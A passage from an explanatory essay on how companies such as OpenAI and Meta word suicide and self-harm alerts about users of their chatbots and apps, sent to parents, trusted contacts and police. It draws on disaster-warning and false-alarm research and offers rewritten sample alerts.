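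To the mother who had already put the chance at 5%, the company could say, "Imagine 2,000 teenagers whose parents are as worried as you were before this message. About 100 of them are at risk, and our system flags 90 of those. It also flags 19 of the other 1,900. So 90 of the 109 teenagers it flags are at risk."

For most parents, a shorter version would do. The company could give its figure for an average flagged user, about 12 of every 100, and add that the chance is much higher if the parents were already seriously worried, and much lower if they know that their child is writing about suicide for another reason. The overconfident father would then have a figure to compare with his own, and the worried mother would know that her estimate should be higher than 12%. The company would also need to ask parents very little, which matters because a parent who has just read the word "suicide"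 is unlikely to fill in a form about prior probabilities.

Before writing that message, though, the company would have to measure how often it wrongly flags teenagers who are writing fiction and how often it wrongly flags teenagers whose parents are already worried. Without those figures, it can't know whether the right numbers for the two families are 0.3% and 83% or much closer together.

When alerting a police officer who has never met the person, the company should give the probability that the person is suicidal, the group that probability refers to, and how many people in that group turned out to be fine. A likelihood ratio alone would be useless at best, because the officer has no knowledge of the person to add and may not know how rare suicidal users are.

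## What the message should say

A parent who reads that about 12 of every 100 people flagged are at risk still doesn't know what the child wrote about, or whether that was an hour ago or last week. A complete alert covers what the company observed and when, what the observation may mean, how sure the company is, who checked, what the recipient should do now, and what the recipient shouldn't conclude.

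### The alerts parents receive

Common Sense Media printed the opening words of two emails that OpenAI sent during its tests of ChatGPT for Teens. In one, quoted earlier, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently detected a prompt" that "may be related to suicide or self-harm". In the other, it told the parent that the child had discussed behaviours that "may be associated with disordered eating".

In the first email, OpenAI uses "may" to hedge about the topic of the prompt, which a reviewer could usually settle by reading it. In the second, it states the topic definitely and uses "may" to hedge about whether the behaviour amounts to disordered eating. The second wording is more useful because nobody can diagnose the writer from a chat about vomiting after meals, although any reader can tell what the chat is about.

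Neither email gave the time of the conversation. In tests before the launch, one alert arrived three hours after the first disclosure that called for crisis help, and another arrived three days after. The word "recently" fits both delays. A mother who reads the alert at work can't tell whether she should leave at once, or whether the worst night was three days ago and her son has been at school since. Adding "on Tuesday at 9.40 p.m." would solve this and reveal almost nothing about the chat.

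The words "a prompt" could also mislead her. Testers had typed hundreds of prompts on the accounts over several weeks before OpenAI sent these emails, and Common Sense Media suspects that alerts depend on this history. If so, she would think OpenAI had acted on one odd remark when it had acted on weeks of prompts.

Meta's alerts about Instagram searches avoid this problem because they describe repeated behaviour. Its newer alerts about chats with Meta AI need more explanation because reviewers approve them even when the teenager's intent is ambiguous. These alerts should state whether the reviewer found a clear statement or one with two possible meanings. Meta's announcement didn't include their wording.

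### The Trusted Contact notice

OpenAI has published a full sample of the alert it sends to an adult's chosen contact. On its help page, OpenAI covers the seven parts as follows:

| Part | What OpenAI writes in the sample |
|---|---|
| What the company observed | A conversation in which the person "discussed suicide" |
| When | "Recently" |
| What it may mean | "A serious safety concern" |
| How sure the company is | "May indicate"; its systems may not interpret every conversation perfectly |
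| Who checked | Nothing |
| What to do now | Reach out, follow a link to tips, and call the emergency services or a helpline if worried about immediate safety |
| What not to conclude | That the alert reflects how the person feels now, or that the contact is responsible for keeping them safe |

The easiest thing for OpenAI to add to the message would be who checked the chat. Trained reviewers approve every alert, yet the sample mentions only "our systems", which sounds like software working alone. In the running example, 12% of the people flagged before review are at risk, compared with 55% of those who remain after it. A friend who thinks nobody has looked at the chat will take the alert less seriously than he should.

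OpenAI also describes the alert in two ways. The sample alert states as fact that the person discussed suicide and says this may indicate a serious concern. *Being someone's trusted contact*, OpenAI's guidance for contacts, says the person "may have discussed suicide" in a way that "indicates" a serious concern. The sample is better because the friend learns that suicide came up and that he has to find out what it meant. The other version could lead him to conclude that if the subject came up at all, the danger is real.

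OpenAI repeats in this guidance that an alert may not "reflect exactly" what someone is experiencing. The word "exactly" makes the likely error sound small, as if the person might be a little less unhappy than the alert suggests, when they may have been writing a screenplay. If OpenAI named the usual causes of mistaken alerts, such as fiction, dark humour and worry about somebody else, the friend would know what to ask about.

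The rest of the guidance is good because it would help a friend find out what OpenAI doesn't know. OpenAI advises the contact to find a private moment, ask plainly about suicide, and then ask whether the person is thinking of doing something today or soon. It adds that, according to research, asking about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts or behaviour. If the person doesn't answer, OpenAI advises the contact to try another way of reaching them and consider asking someone else they trust to check.

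But a contact who doesn't follow the link won't read any of this. The advice to ask directly about suicide takes one sentence and should be in the alert.

One suggested opening line is "You have not seemed like yourself lately". The friend may not have noticed any change, and the user already knows from the notice in the chat that OpenAI might contact the friend. It would be more honest for the friend to say he got a message from ChatGPT and wanted to see how the user was.

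### What disaster researchers recommend

People who write warnings about floods and chemical leaks have faced similar problems for much longer. Mileti and Sorensen (1990), in *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings*, reviewed more than 200 studies for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency. They concluded that a warning should cover the hazard, its location, the time, what people should do and who is issuing the warning. *Key elements of effective warnings*, a recent guide on the United Nations website PreventionWeb, lists the same five items.

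Most of these carry over easily. The equivalent of "location" is less obvious, but a company does have to say which account it is writing about. The person using the account may not be its owner, since a younger brother, for example, may have borrowed the phone.

Mileti and Sorensen want the hazard described well enough that people see why the advice makes sense. If people know that the danger is in the air, they understand why they should close the windows. Similarly, a parent who knows that her son wrote about wanting to die will understand why she should ask him about suicide.

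They also recommend specific instructions. They suggest "ground higher than the top of City Hall" instead of "Get to high ground", because people differ on what counts as high. "Check in with your teen" is vague in the same way. A parent can ask whether everything is all right, hear "fine", and believe she has checked in.

Their most useful advice for alerts is to be open about what nobody knows and firm about what to do. In their example, officials admit that they can't tell whether there is a bomb in a skyscraper but recommend that everyone leave now. A company that sends an alert has already decided that the probability is high enough to justify one, so it can write "We don't know whether he meant it. Please talk to him tonight." If it also hedges the advice, as in "you may wish to consider checking in", a parent could easily put off the conversation.

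Mileti and Sorensen argue that warnings don't have to be short, contrary to common belief. In a major emergency, people who would normally ignore a long message want to know a great deal, and if the warning leaves gaps, they fill them by asking neighbours and relatives or relying on superstition. A mother who gets one vague sentence about suicide will have just as many questions. OpenAI's support staff can't show her the chat, so the obvious place to look is her daughter's phone. If the alert leaves out the time and general nature of the messages to protect the girl's privacy, her mother may read all of them.

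A text message still has little room, so the company can put the time, the topic and the main instruction in the text and everything else in an email. It can also explain a lot beforehand. According to the National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), an American review of warning research, people act more promptly if they already know about the hazard, the recommended action and how a warning might reach them. Before Meta sent any of its Instagram alerts, it told both parents and teenagers that the alerts were coming. Nobody is frightened yet at that point, so it is a good time to explain how often an alert is wrong.

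### Urgency, severity and certainty

Warning agencies in many countries exchange alerts in a standard format called the Common Alerting Protocol. It has separate fields for three things that ordinary language tends to mix up:

- *Urgency* is how soon people need to act. The values include "immediate", "expected" (within about an hour) and "future".
- *Severity* is how bad the event would be, from "minor" to "extreme".
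- *Certainty* is how likely the event is. "Observed" means that it has happened or is happening, "likely" means a chance above about 50%, "possible" means about 50% or less, and "unlikely" means close to zero.

An agency can also enter "unknown" in any of the fields. FEMA's list of what a warning should include likewise separates magnitude (how bad the impact will be) from likelihood.

In the running example, an unreviewed flag would be "extreme" in severity, because someone could die, but only "possible" in certainty, because the chance is 12%. After review the chance is 55%, which counts as "likely". The urgency is "unknown" unless the person mentioned a time.

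A friend who reads "a serious safety concern" could take "serious" to mean that suicide is a grave matter, that the person is very probably suicidal, or that something may happen tonight. These call for different responses. If the reviewer saw a plan for this evening, the friend should leave work. If the reviewer saw several sad messages but no plan, a phone call after work may be enough. OpenAI's sample message leaves the friend to decide whether he is "concerned about immediate safety" without any information about how immediate the danger looked.

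Companies should copy the separate fields but replace the labels with a number for certainty and a plain sentence for urgency, such as "She wrote that she might do it this weekend."

### Panic and delay

When Meta announced its Instagram alerts, Andy Burrows of the Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, objected that the "flimsy notifications" would leave parents "panicked and ill-prepared". Ian Russell founded the charity after his 14-year-old daughter Molly died in 2017. In KBC's *Instagram to alert parents if teens search for self-harm and suicide content*, he imagines getting a message at work that "your child is thinking of ending their life" and says he doesn't know how he would react.

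Disaster research offers some reassurance that people rarely panic, contrary to widespread belief. *The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) reports this after summarising decades of studies of how people respond to hurricanes, floods, volcanic eruptions and chemical accidents. When people respond badly to a disaster, it is usually because they have too little information, and less often because they can't think straight. Mileti and Sorensen also list public panic among the myths about warnings.

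Delay is much more common. In the face of evidence that something is wrong, people routinely try to go on seeing their surroundings as normal. Many people who get hurricane warnings wait until the last minute to leave, by which time the roads are full and the weather is worse. Lindell and Perry's model describes what people do in the meantime as a series of questions:

1. Is there a real threat that I need to pay attention to?
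2. Do I need to protect myself?
3. What could I do?
4. Which of those is best?
5. Do I need to do it now?

Few people go through all five in order, and someone who trusts the source completely may simply obey. But if a warning leaves a question unanswered, people tend to stop and look for more information, most often about how certain, severe and immediate the threat is. Lindell and Perry warn that this search can go on until it is too late to act.

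OpenAI's wording, "may be related to suicide or self-harm," doesn't tell a parent what her child said. She might call her husband, the school, and a friend whose son had something similar, and wait for each of them to reply, but none of them has read the chat. In the mental health apps for teenagers that Common Sense Media evaluated, an explicit disclosure led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. A call costs a company far more than an email, but it lets the parent ask questions.

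The finding that people delay after a warning probably applies to parents better than the finding that they rarely panic. A parent has a strong motive to see a child as normal, and teenagers are often moody for harmless reasons. People facing a hurricane can see their neighbours packing their cars, but a parent who gets an alert sees nobody else reacting and may be too embarrassed to tell anyone about it.

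Someone who is scared of a flood wants to get away from the water, as the authorities recommend, but a father who is scared for his daughter may want to shout at her, take her phone away or demand to know why she told a chatbot and not him. He isn't panicking in the disaster researchers' sense, but he may still make things worse. The research is therefore a good reason not to withhold facts from parents for fear of panic, but it doesn't show that they will use the facts well. This makes Burrows's complaint that parents will be ill-prepared stronger than his complaint that they will panic.

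When a disaster strikes quickly, families who are apart seldom evacuate until they have found each other or agreed where to meet. The parent at work in Russell's example will try to reach the child before doing anything else, so the alert should cover what to do if the child doesn't pick up.

### Giving the recipient something to do

A company might try to prevent delay by making the alert more frightening. Tannenbaum and colleagues' 2015 meta-analysis, *Appealing to Fear*, pooled experiments on frightening messages, most of them about health. The messages generally changed what people thought, intended and did, and they worked better when they also assured people that they could do something about the threat. The analysis found no circumstances in which the messages backfired.

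That last finding doesn't justify alarming a parent about a child who is probably fine. Messages in this research typically urge people to protect themselves from a known danger, such as smoking. An alert to a parent may be wrong, and it is about the child, who will have to live with the parent's reaction. The finding about giving people something to do is easier to apply, because it does no harm when the alert is a false alarm.

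A survey of people living near petrochemical plants supports the same conclusion. For *Risk Communication Emergency Response Preparedness*, researchers telephoned 400 residents in each of four years between 1995 and 2012 and asked whether they would shelter indoors after a chemical release. Residents' views of sheltering and of what others expected predicted their intentions, but how threatening they found the chemicals did not. The survey measured only intentions, in one community with a familiar hazard, and parents may respond differently. Still, if a mother hesitates because she doesn't know what to say to her son, an alert might help by giving her a sentence she can say to him, whereas making the alert more alarming won't.

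### What parents and experts want

In *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues (2026) showed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18 12 invented exchanges between a child and a chatbot. Twenty of the parents wanted alerts about worrying activity, 13 wanted full transcripts afterwards and 8 wanted summaries, and many wanted more than one. Parents of older children were less likely to ask for transcripts. One parent wanted the whole exchange because it would reveal more about "where my child is coming from".

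The exchanges covered topics like getting round a school firewall, lighting fires and a request for nude pictures, so the numbers may not hold for suicide. The parents were also predicting what they would want, and people often want more information in an interview than they can use when an alert arrives at midnight.

In the main study of *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025), 8 parents and 13 experts in developmental psychology read excerpts from real conversations and discussed what should happen. Young people had donated the conversations from Character.ai, a service where users chat with invented characters. The parents tended to judge a conversation by single events, so one mention of suicide made it high risk. The experts looked for patterns, such as repeated references to self-harm. Many parents also wanted alerts about sex, drugs, bullying and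 disturbing characters, whereas the experts would involve parents only in a crisis. One expert thought no young person would willingly use a service that logged every conversation for their parents.

The two groups agreed more about what an alert should say than about when to send one. Both wanted context, guidance and sources of help, and neither favoured raw transcripts. One participant asked for an overview of what the chat was about and why the system had flagged it, and another wanted figures on how often the behaviour recurred. Another suggested colour codes such as "code purple". These would be quick to read, but each would combine severity, urgency and certainty in a single label that parents would have to look up.

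Current alerts contain much less context than these parents asked for because of privacy. Neither study asked teenagers what their parents should see, although teenagers have the most to lose. One character that Common Sense Media invented for its tests, Amara, is a 14-year-old who lives with an abusive father and complains about him to ChatGPT. A summary of "what the chat was about" would have revealed her complaints to him.

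A company can settle most of these conflicts by asking whether a detail would change what the recipient does in the next few hours. The time of the conversation or a deadline would. If a girl wrote about taking the painkillers in the bathroom cabinet, her parents need to know, because they can lock the cabinet. They don't need to know that she had argued with her boyfriend or was unsure about her sexuality, even if that was why she was upset. She can tell them herself, and that will probably go better if they haven't already read her account of it.

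If alerts mention a plan whenever a child has typed one, parents may be reassured when an alert doesn't mention one. In those alerts, the company should add that the child may have a plan she didn't mention.

### Two alerts rewritten

The opening of OpenAI's email about self-harm is vague. Here is a fuller version for an invented 15-year-old called Anna, using the running example's figures after human review:

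> Between 9.40 and 10 p.m. on Tuesday, someone using Anna's account wrote several messages about wanting to die. A trained reviewer read them at 10.15 and thought Anna might mean it. The messages didn't mention a plan, but she may have one. Please talk to Anna tonight, in private. Ask her directly whether she is thinking about killing herself. Asking won't put the idea in her head. If she says yes, stay with her and call [crisis line] together. If she may be in immediate danger, call [emergency number]. If you can't reach her, ask an adult she trusts to find her. We could be wrong. For every 100 people we send this kind of message about, roughly 55 are at risk and 45 are not. Some of the 45 were joking or writing a story. Anna is more likely to be at risk if you were already worried about her. To protect her privacy, we don't share what she wrote. We may miss later messages, so please don't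 assume she is well if you don't hear from us again.

The revised message gives the exact time instead of "recently" and uses "several messages" instead of "a prompt". It refers to "someone using Anna's account" because another person might have borrowed her phone. The company now states the topic as a fact and hedges only about what Anna meant, which it doesn't know. The message mentions the reviewer because a parent should give more weight to a chat that a person has read. The sentence about a plan indicates how urgent the situation is.

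The instructions come before the doubts because many people will read only the first few lines on a locked screen, and the advice is the same whether the chance is 55% or 30%. They include a question that the parent can repeat word for word. The number gives the parent a reason to listen if Anna says it was a story, but also not to accept that answer too quickly. If the company hasn't measured how often its alerts are right, it should say so instead of giving a number.

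The message that Russell imagined, "your child is thinking of ending their life", is alarming because it presents an inference as a fact. Suppose that all the company knows is that a 14-year-old called Leo made four searches on a social media app:

> Between 3 and 4 p.m. today, someone using Leo's account searched four times for words about suicide or self-harm. We blocked the searches and showed where to get help. We don't know the reason for the searches. Leo may be thinking about hurting himself, or he may be worried about a friend or curious about something he saw. Our software sent this message automatically, and nobody has reviewed it. Please call Leo now to find out where he is and how he is. If he doesn't answer, ask an adult nearby to check on him. If you think he is in danger now, call [emergency number]. When you can talk in private today, tell him about this message and ask whether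 he has been thinking about hurting himself.

The revised message reports what Leo did instead of making a claim about his thoughts. It gives the dangerous explanation before the harmless ones so that the parent doesn't stop at the first comforting reason. It leaves out a percentage because one can't be worked out from a count of searches. It also tells the parent that no person has checked, which is a good reason not to accuse Leo of anything. The call comes first because a parent at work can make it in a minute and would find a text about suicide hard to ignore until the evening. Telling Leo about the message means the parent doesn't have to invent a reason for asking.

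## What repeated false alarms do to recipients

Most parents would act on a first message like the one about Anna. If she turned out to be fine, and the same thing happened twice more, they might leave the fourth message until the weekend. This loss of response is called the *cry wolf effect*. Most of the evidence comes from studies of simulated control panels and weather warnings, though one trial with doctors studied a situation closer to suicide alerts.

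### Compliance and reliance

People can trust an alarm system in two ways. *Compliance* means acting when the alarm sounds, and *reliance* means relaxing when it doesn't. A mother complies if she talks to her son after an alert, and relies on the system if she worries less in weeks without one. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, because they show that the alarm can sound when nothing is wrong, and misses should reduce only reliance, because they show that it can stay silent when something is.

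Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. The students used a joystick to track a drifting target while watching a hard-to-read gauge. They pressed a key when the needle left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. Some students had no help with the gauge. The others heard a synthetic voice announce failures, and this aid was either perfect or wrong in 40% of trials. The researchers told these students which kind of mistake to expect.

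| Aid | Failures announced | False alarms | Share of alarms that were right | Response time when an alarm was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.91 seconds (same trials, no alarm) |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 | 100% | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 | 100% | 0.37 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 | 56% | 1.69 seconds |

Students whose aid missed failures still responded to its alarms at full speed, but they tracked the target worse than students with a perfect aid because they kept looking at the gauge. Misses therefore reduced reliance but not compliance, as the theory predicts.

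False alarms damaged both. Students took four times as long to respond to a correct alarm as they did with the perfect aid, probably because they checked the gauge first. They also tracked the target badly while the voice was silent, even though this aid never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge. They were worse at detecting failures than students with no aid.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that this happened because false alarms are easy to notice, while a miss may be discovered later or never. Someone who notices many false alarms may decide that the system is bad at everything. But false alarms don't always do more harm than misses. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), student pilots complied less with a traffic alert as its false alarms increased, yet did better at their other task, and the researchers concluded that misses were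 more harmful.

Of the alarms from the aid prone to false alarms, 56% were correct, close to the 55% of alerts that are correct after human review in the running example. A system with that accuracy could still lose the trust of someone who receives dozens of its alerts. The students could check the gauge in a second or two, but a mother can check an alert only by talking to her son, which is the action recommended in the alert. For her, the equivalent of a slow response would be to watch him for a few days before talking to him.

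In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), Wickens and Dixon pooled results from 20 studies and found that people did worse with an automated aid than without one if it was right less than about 70% of the time. People tended to depend on a bad aid when they were busy, even though they could have ignored it.

A company should not use that 70% as a standard for alerts. It measures overall accuracy, and the invented classifier would easily exceed it even though most of its flags are wrong. The figure also comes from experiments in which faults were common. The review doesn't give a minimum for the share of alarms that are right.

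### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, and the proportion varies from place to place. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used this variation to test for a cry wolf effect in deaths and injuries from 1986 to 2004. After adjusting for other differences between the tornadoes, such as intensity, they found that expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher where the proportion of false alarms was one standard deviation higher.

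These effects are large, and deaths are a much better measure than what people say they would do. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning. Places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier, and a statistical model can adjust only for the differences it includes.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In the summer of 2016, they ran four online surveys of people in the southeastern United States and kept about 4,050 responses. They matched each person's postcode to the local record of warnings. In the average participant's county, about 88% of warnings over the previous five years had been false, but participants put the figure at 39% on average. Their estimates did not correlate with the real false alarm ratios, which also did not predict whether people said they had acted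 after a warning.

Participants who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report having acted, which is not what we would expect if false alarms made people complacent. About 58% said that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, although 44% said it would make them more critical. Participants reported feeling much more relief and gratitude when a tornado didn't come than during the warning, and no more anger.

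Lim and colleagues conclude that worries about false alarms may be overblown, but their results are weaker evidence for this than they first appear. About 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning had been false, and few lived in counties with a good record to compare them with. The standard errors for the second pair of surveys are also large enough to allow for anything from an 8% fall to an 18% rise in the odds of acting when the real false alarm ratio is one standard deviation higher. The study could therefore have missed a modest cry wolf effect.

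People may also react to a poor warning record without being able to describe it. Lim and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 804 people by Trainor and others, in which the actual false alarm ratio did not predict what people believed about false alarms but did predict whether they took protective action. So false alarms probably do affect how people respond to tornado warnings, but nobody has established by how much.

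### False alarms in a game about icy roads

Experiments can control how often an alarm is wrong. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), students played managers of a company that kept a town's roads free of ice. On each of 60 nights, they saw a temperature forecast and chose whether to spend $1,000 on salt. If they didn't salt the roads and the temperature fell to freezing, they lost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. The money was imaginary, but good players won a few real dollars.

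Most of the students also got advice from a computer program, which recommended salting whenever the chance of freezing passed a threshold of 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), reports that 53% to 68% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms, with the lowest share at the highest threshold.

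Students followed the advice most at the 20% and 30% thresholds. At 10%, there were too many false alarms, and at 40%, the program gave no warning on many freezing nights. Moving the threshold from 20% to 30% did not significantly change compliance, trust or the quality of decisions. A company that raises its threshold slightly to win back recipients may therefore miss more people without winning any recipients back.

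Students' reported trust also did not match their behaviour. They gave the 40% program the highest average trust ratings, but its advice had no more influence on their choices than no advice at all. If a company asks parents how much they trust its alerts, their answers may not show what they will do when one arrives.

The game differs from tornado warnings in ways that probably explain much of the disagreement. The students found out immediately whether each recommendation had been right, and did so 60 times in one sitting. In Lim's surveys, the average participant's county had received about 13 tornado warnings in five years, and a resident may never learn whether a tornado touched down a few miles away. Spreading salt unnecessarily was a loss, whereas people who shelter unnecessarily lose a few minutes and are glad to be safe. The studies also used different measures. Simmons and Sutter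 counted casualties, Lim and colleagues asked people what they remembered doing, and LeClerc and Joslyn recorded every choice.

None of this work compares a system that is often wrong with one that is rarely wrong. Even the best advice in the game was a false alarm more than half the time. In the running example, human review cuts the share of alerts that are false alarms from 88% to 45%. That is a much bigger change than any group in the game experienced, so human review might increase compliance more than LeClerc and Joslyn's results suggest.

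### Whether a probability softens the damage

LeClerc and Joslyn found that adding the chance of freezing to the advice helped more than changing the threshold. Among students with the 20% program, including the probability increased compliance and cut the money they lost through avoidable mistakes from about $130 to $71 a night. A student who reads "there is a 25% chance of freezing" before a mild night has no reason to think the forecast was wrong.

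Joslyn and LeClerc had tested this more directly in experiments published in 2012, which LeClerc describes in detail. In the first, 304 students played a 120-night version of the game in which the forecasts' typical error doubled for half the nights. Some students saw only a temperature, some saw a temperature with advice, and others saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a number of "days like this" out of 100.

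All the students made worse decisions with the less accurate forecasts, but those who had seen a probability were affected less. LeClerc looked at the nights on which salting was the right choice with either set of forecasts. With the less accurate set, students who hadn't seen a probability salted on 58% of those nights, down from 63%, while students who had seen one salted on 72%, up from 64%. The students without a probability seem to have lost trust in the forecasts, while those with one could see that the risk had risen.

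But students who saw the worse forecasts first did no better with a probability than without one, and their decisions stayed poor after the forecasts improved. A company that adds a probability only after recipients have started to complain may be too late.

The probability also had a drawback when the risk was low but still high enough to justify acting. When the chance of freezing was 17% to 23%, students who saw it as a percentage wrongly left the roads untreated 65% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw a count out of 100 and 51% for those who got advice or a plain forecast. A parent who reads that the chance is 12% might also decide that it is too small to act on, even if it is above the parent's own threshold. This is a reason to prefer the count and to put a clear instruction beside it. But an instruction does not fully solve the problem, because students in a later experiment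 who got both a number and advice still failed to salt the roads on more than half of the nights when the risk was low but high enough to justify it.

In the first experiment, students given only advice followed it for an average of three nights before abandoning it. In a second, with 169 students, the researchers told some of them how the program worked out its advice, and told others that unnecessary salting was fine because it would pay off in the long run. Neither explanation increased trust or improved decisions compared with advice alone. OpenAI and Meta have both said they would rather send a needless alert than miss a real danger. If parents are like these students, that explanation won't keep them listening after several false alarms, but including a probability in each message might.

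### Alarms with more than one level

A *graded alarm* has several levels, such as amber for a possible danger and red for a probable one. It conveys probability more crudely, but people can take it in at a glance. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested the idea in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988). Participants tracked a target while deciding whether sets of four numbers indicated a problem. An aid used either colours or synthetic speech to tell them how likely a problem was. The levels helped people divide their attention between the two tasks without necessarily adding to their mental load.

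Later results are less encouraging. Student pilots in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* did no better with a three-level alert than with a two-level one. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, an aid gave people a yes-or-no answer and a certainty estimate on every trial. The aid was fairly accurate, but people used it poorly and gained much less from it than pairs of people gain from working together.

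An extra alert level is useful only if it changes what the recipient does. Suppose reviewers in the running example split their 2,214 alerts into 700 red ones, of which 595 are right, and 1,514 amber ones, of which 620 are right. A red alert then means an 85% chance that the person is at risk, and an amber one means 41%. A school counsellor with six alerts could see the red cases first and the amber ones before the end of the day. A father with one alert about his daughter should talk to her tonight whichever colour it is, so the colour doesn't help him, and amber could give him a reason to put off the conversation.

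That delay would matter because more of the people at risk are in the amber group (620) than in the red group (595). Recipients who handle many alerts might also learn that amber is usually a false alarm and start to ignore it. The company would then have worsened the response to more people at risk than it helped.

People also need time to learn what the levels mean. A counsellor can learn over a term what amber usually turns out to mean, but a parent who sees the word once has to guess, so a sentence that includes the number works better for parents.

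### Doctors and suicide alerts

Doctors get computer alerts all day about drug interactions, allergies and overdue tests, and many don't matter for the patient in front of them. Hospitals call it *alert fatigue* when doctors start dismissing alerts without reading them. An alert that interrupts the doctor's work is harder to miss, but if every alert interrupts, doctors get used to closing them.

The closest clinical test of suicide alerts comes from neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The center's software uses health records to estimate a patient's chance of attempting suicide in the next 30 days. Walsh (2023), in *Implementation barriers to suicide prevention-focused clinical decision support*, explains that such alerts may be most useful where suicide prevention is not a usual part of care.

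Most suicide-risk alerts concern people who will not attempt suicide soon. In *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021) ran suicide-risk software in the background for 77,973 patients. In the group with the highest scores, about 1 in 23 later reported suicidal thoughts and 1 in 271 attempted suicide. The researchers still judged the software worth using because calculating a score takes no extra work and a high score leads only to asking the patient some questions.

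*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of notifying doctors about patients with high suicide risk scores. The study randomly assigned 596 visits by these patients to either an alert that interrupted the doctor's work or a notice in the patient's electronic chart that the doctor could overlook. Doctors decided to screen the patient at 42% of visits with the interrupting alert (121 of 289) and at 4% of visits with the chart notice (12 of 307).

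Decisions to screen did not always lead to a screening. The researchers read the records of every visit and found a written assessment of suicide risk for 63 (22%) of the visits with an interrupting alert and 11 (4%) of the others. That difference is still large, but only about half as large as the headline result.

The trial shows that an interrupting alert gets more doctors to ask. It could not show whether asking helped anyone, because the records contained no suicidal thoughts or attempts in either group during follow-up. At the rate in the earlier study, 596 visits would lead to only about two attempts, so even a very effective alert could have prevented very few. Walsh and colleagues also did not measure how patients felt about the questions, or whether doctors would keep responding after years of alerts. The trial lasted six months, and new alerts tend to get more attention than old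 ones.

A larger trial should help show whether a suicide risk model is beneficial. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* (2025) describes a plan to introduce one for mental health patients in three American health systems and compare it with usual care. Under usual care, the process may stop if a patient skips a questionnaire or denies having suicidal thoughts.

The Vanderbilt result suggests that companies should not rely on email alone, because an email that sits unread among 50 others resembles the notice in the chart. OpenAI is right to send text messages and push notifications as well. Parents also have less reason than doctors to be tired of interruptions about suicide, as long as companies don't use the same urgent format to announce new features.

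### Who is likely to stop responding

For most parents, losing trust through repeated false alarms is not the main danger. A parent may get one alert in a lifetime, whereas people hear many tornado warnings, and the students in these experiments heard dozens of alarms within an hour or two. In the running example, reviewers let through 999 false alarms a week among 998,500 people who are fine. If these fell at random, about 5% of families with a child who is fine would get one in a year, and very few would get three.

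But the same children tend to set off the classifier repeatedly. At the extreme, the same 999 families would get all the false alarms, one every week. The parents of a teenager who writes horror stories could get ten false alarms before she becomes depressed, and then ignore the eleventh alert, which is correct. An average false-alarm rate would not show this. A company should count false alarms per family and change its wording for parents it has alerted before. It could say, for example, "We have sent you three messages like this since March. This one is different because she mentioned a date."

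Parents will also find it hard to tell which alerts were false. The students saw the temperature immediately afterwards, but a father who believes his child's false denial will count a correct alert as a false alarm and trust the next one less. He may also form an opinion of the system from other people's stories before he receives an alert. In Lim's surveys, participants' opinions about false alarms were unrelated to their own county's record.

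The relief people feel when a tornado misses them may only partly carry over to false alarms about someone's mental state, since no one in the weather studies had to face a person who had been wrongly suspected of something. A parent may be grateful that their child is safe, but a teenager who had to explain a joke at midnight may be furious, and the parent may hesitate before asking again.

School staff and police officers are much more like the participants in this research, because they can receive alerts about many different people while doing other work. A counsellor who has looked into 30 false alarms in a term has had roughly the same experience as Dixon's students, and like them she may become slower to act on correct alerts.

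How repeated false alarms affect the police depends on who receives the referrals. OpenAI's referrals, a little over 200 in three months, could be spread so thinly that a local force never sees a second one. Staff at a national contact point that receives all of a country's referrals would soon form a view of how often they are right. They would also be well placed to record how many were right or wrong and send those totals to the company. The company could then state in each new referral how often past ones were right, so that officers don't have to guess from the last few visits.

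## Telling the person what the system inferred

A company can also tell the person herself, who is often still typing when the software flags her conversation. Unlike a parent or a police officer, she usually knows whether the inference is right. If she was writing a story or complaining about her job, she can say so. If she is suicidal, she already knows it and learns only that the software flagged her conversation. But a person who is losing touch with reality may not realise that anything is wrong.

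### From an offer of help to a warning

Suppose a woman types "I can't do this any more" and the classifier flags it. The chatbot could respond in several ways, which the table lists from the least explicit to the most:

| Approach | What the chatbot might write | If the flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Offer help without giving a reason | "If you ever need to talk to someone, [crisis line] is open all night." | She ignores it |
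| Describe what the software noticed | "You wrote that you can't do this any more." | She explains that she meant her job |
| Ask a direct question | "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" | She says no, perhaps with some surprise |
| Name a possible condition | "These can be signs of depression." | She may begin to wonder whether she is depressed |
| Warn that someone else may be told | "We may contact your sister about this." | She learns that a throwaway remark could reach her sister |

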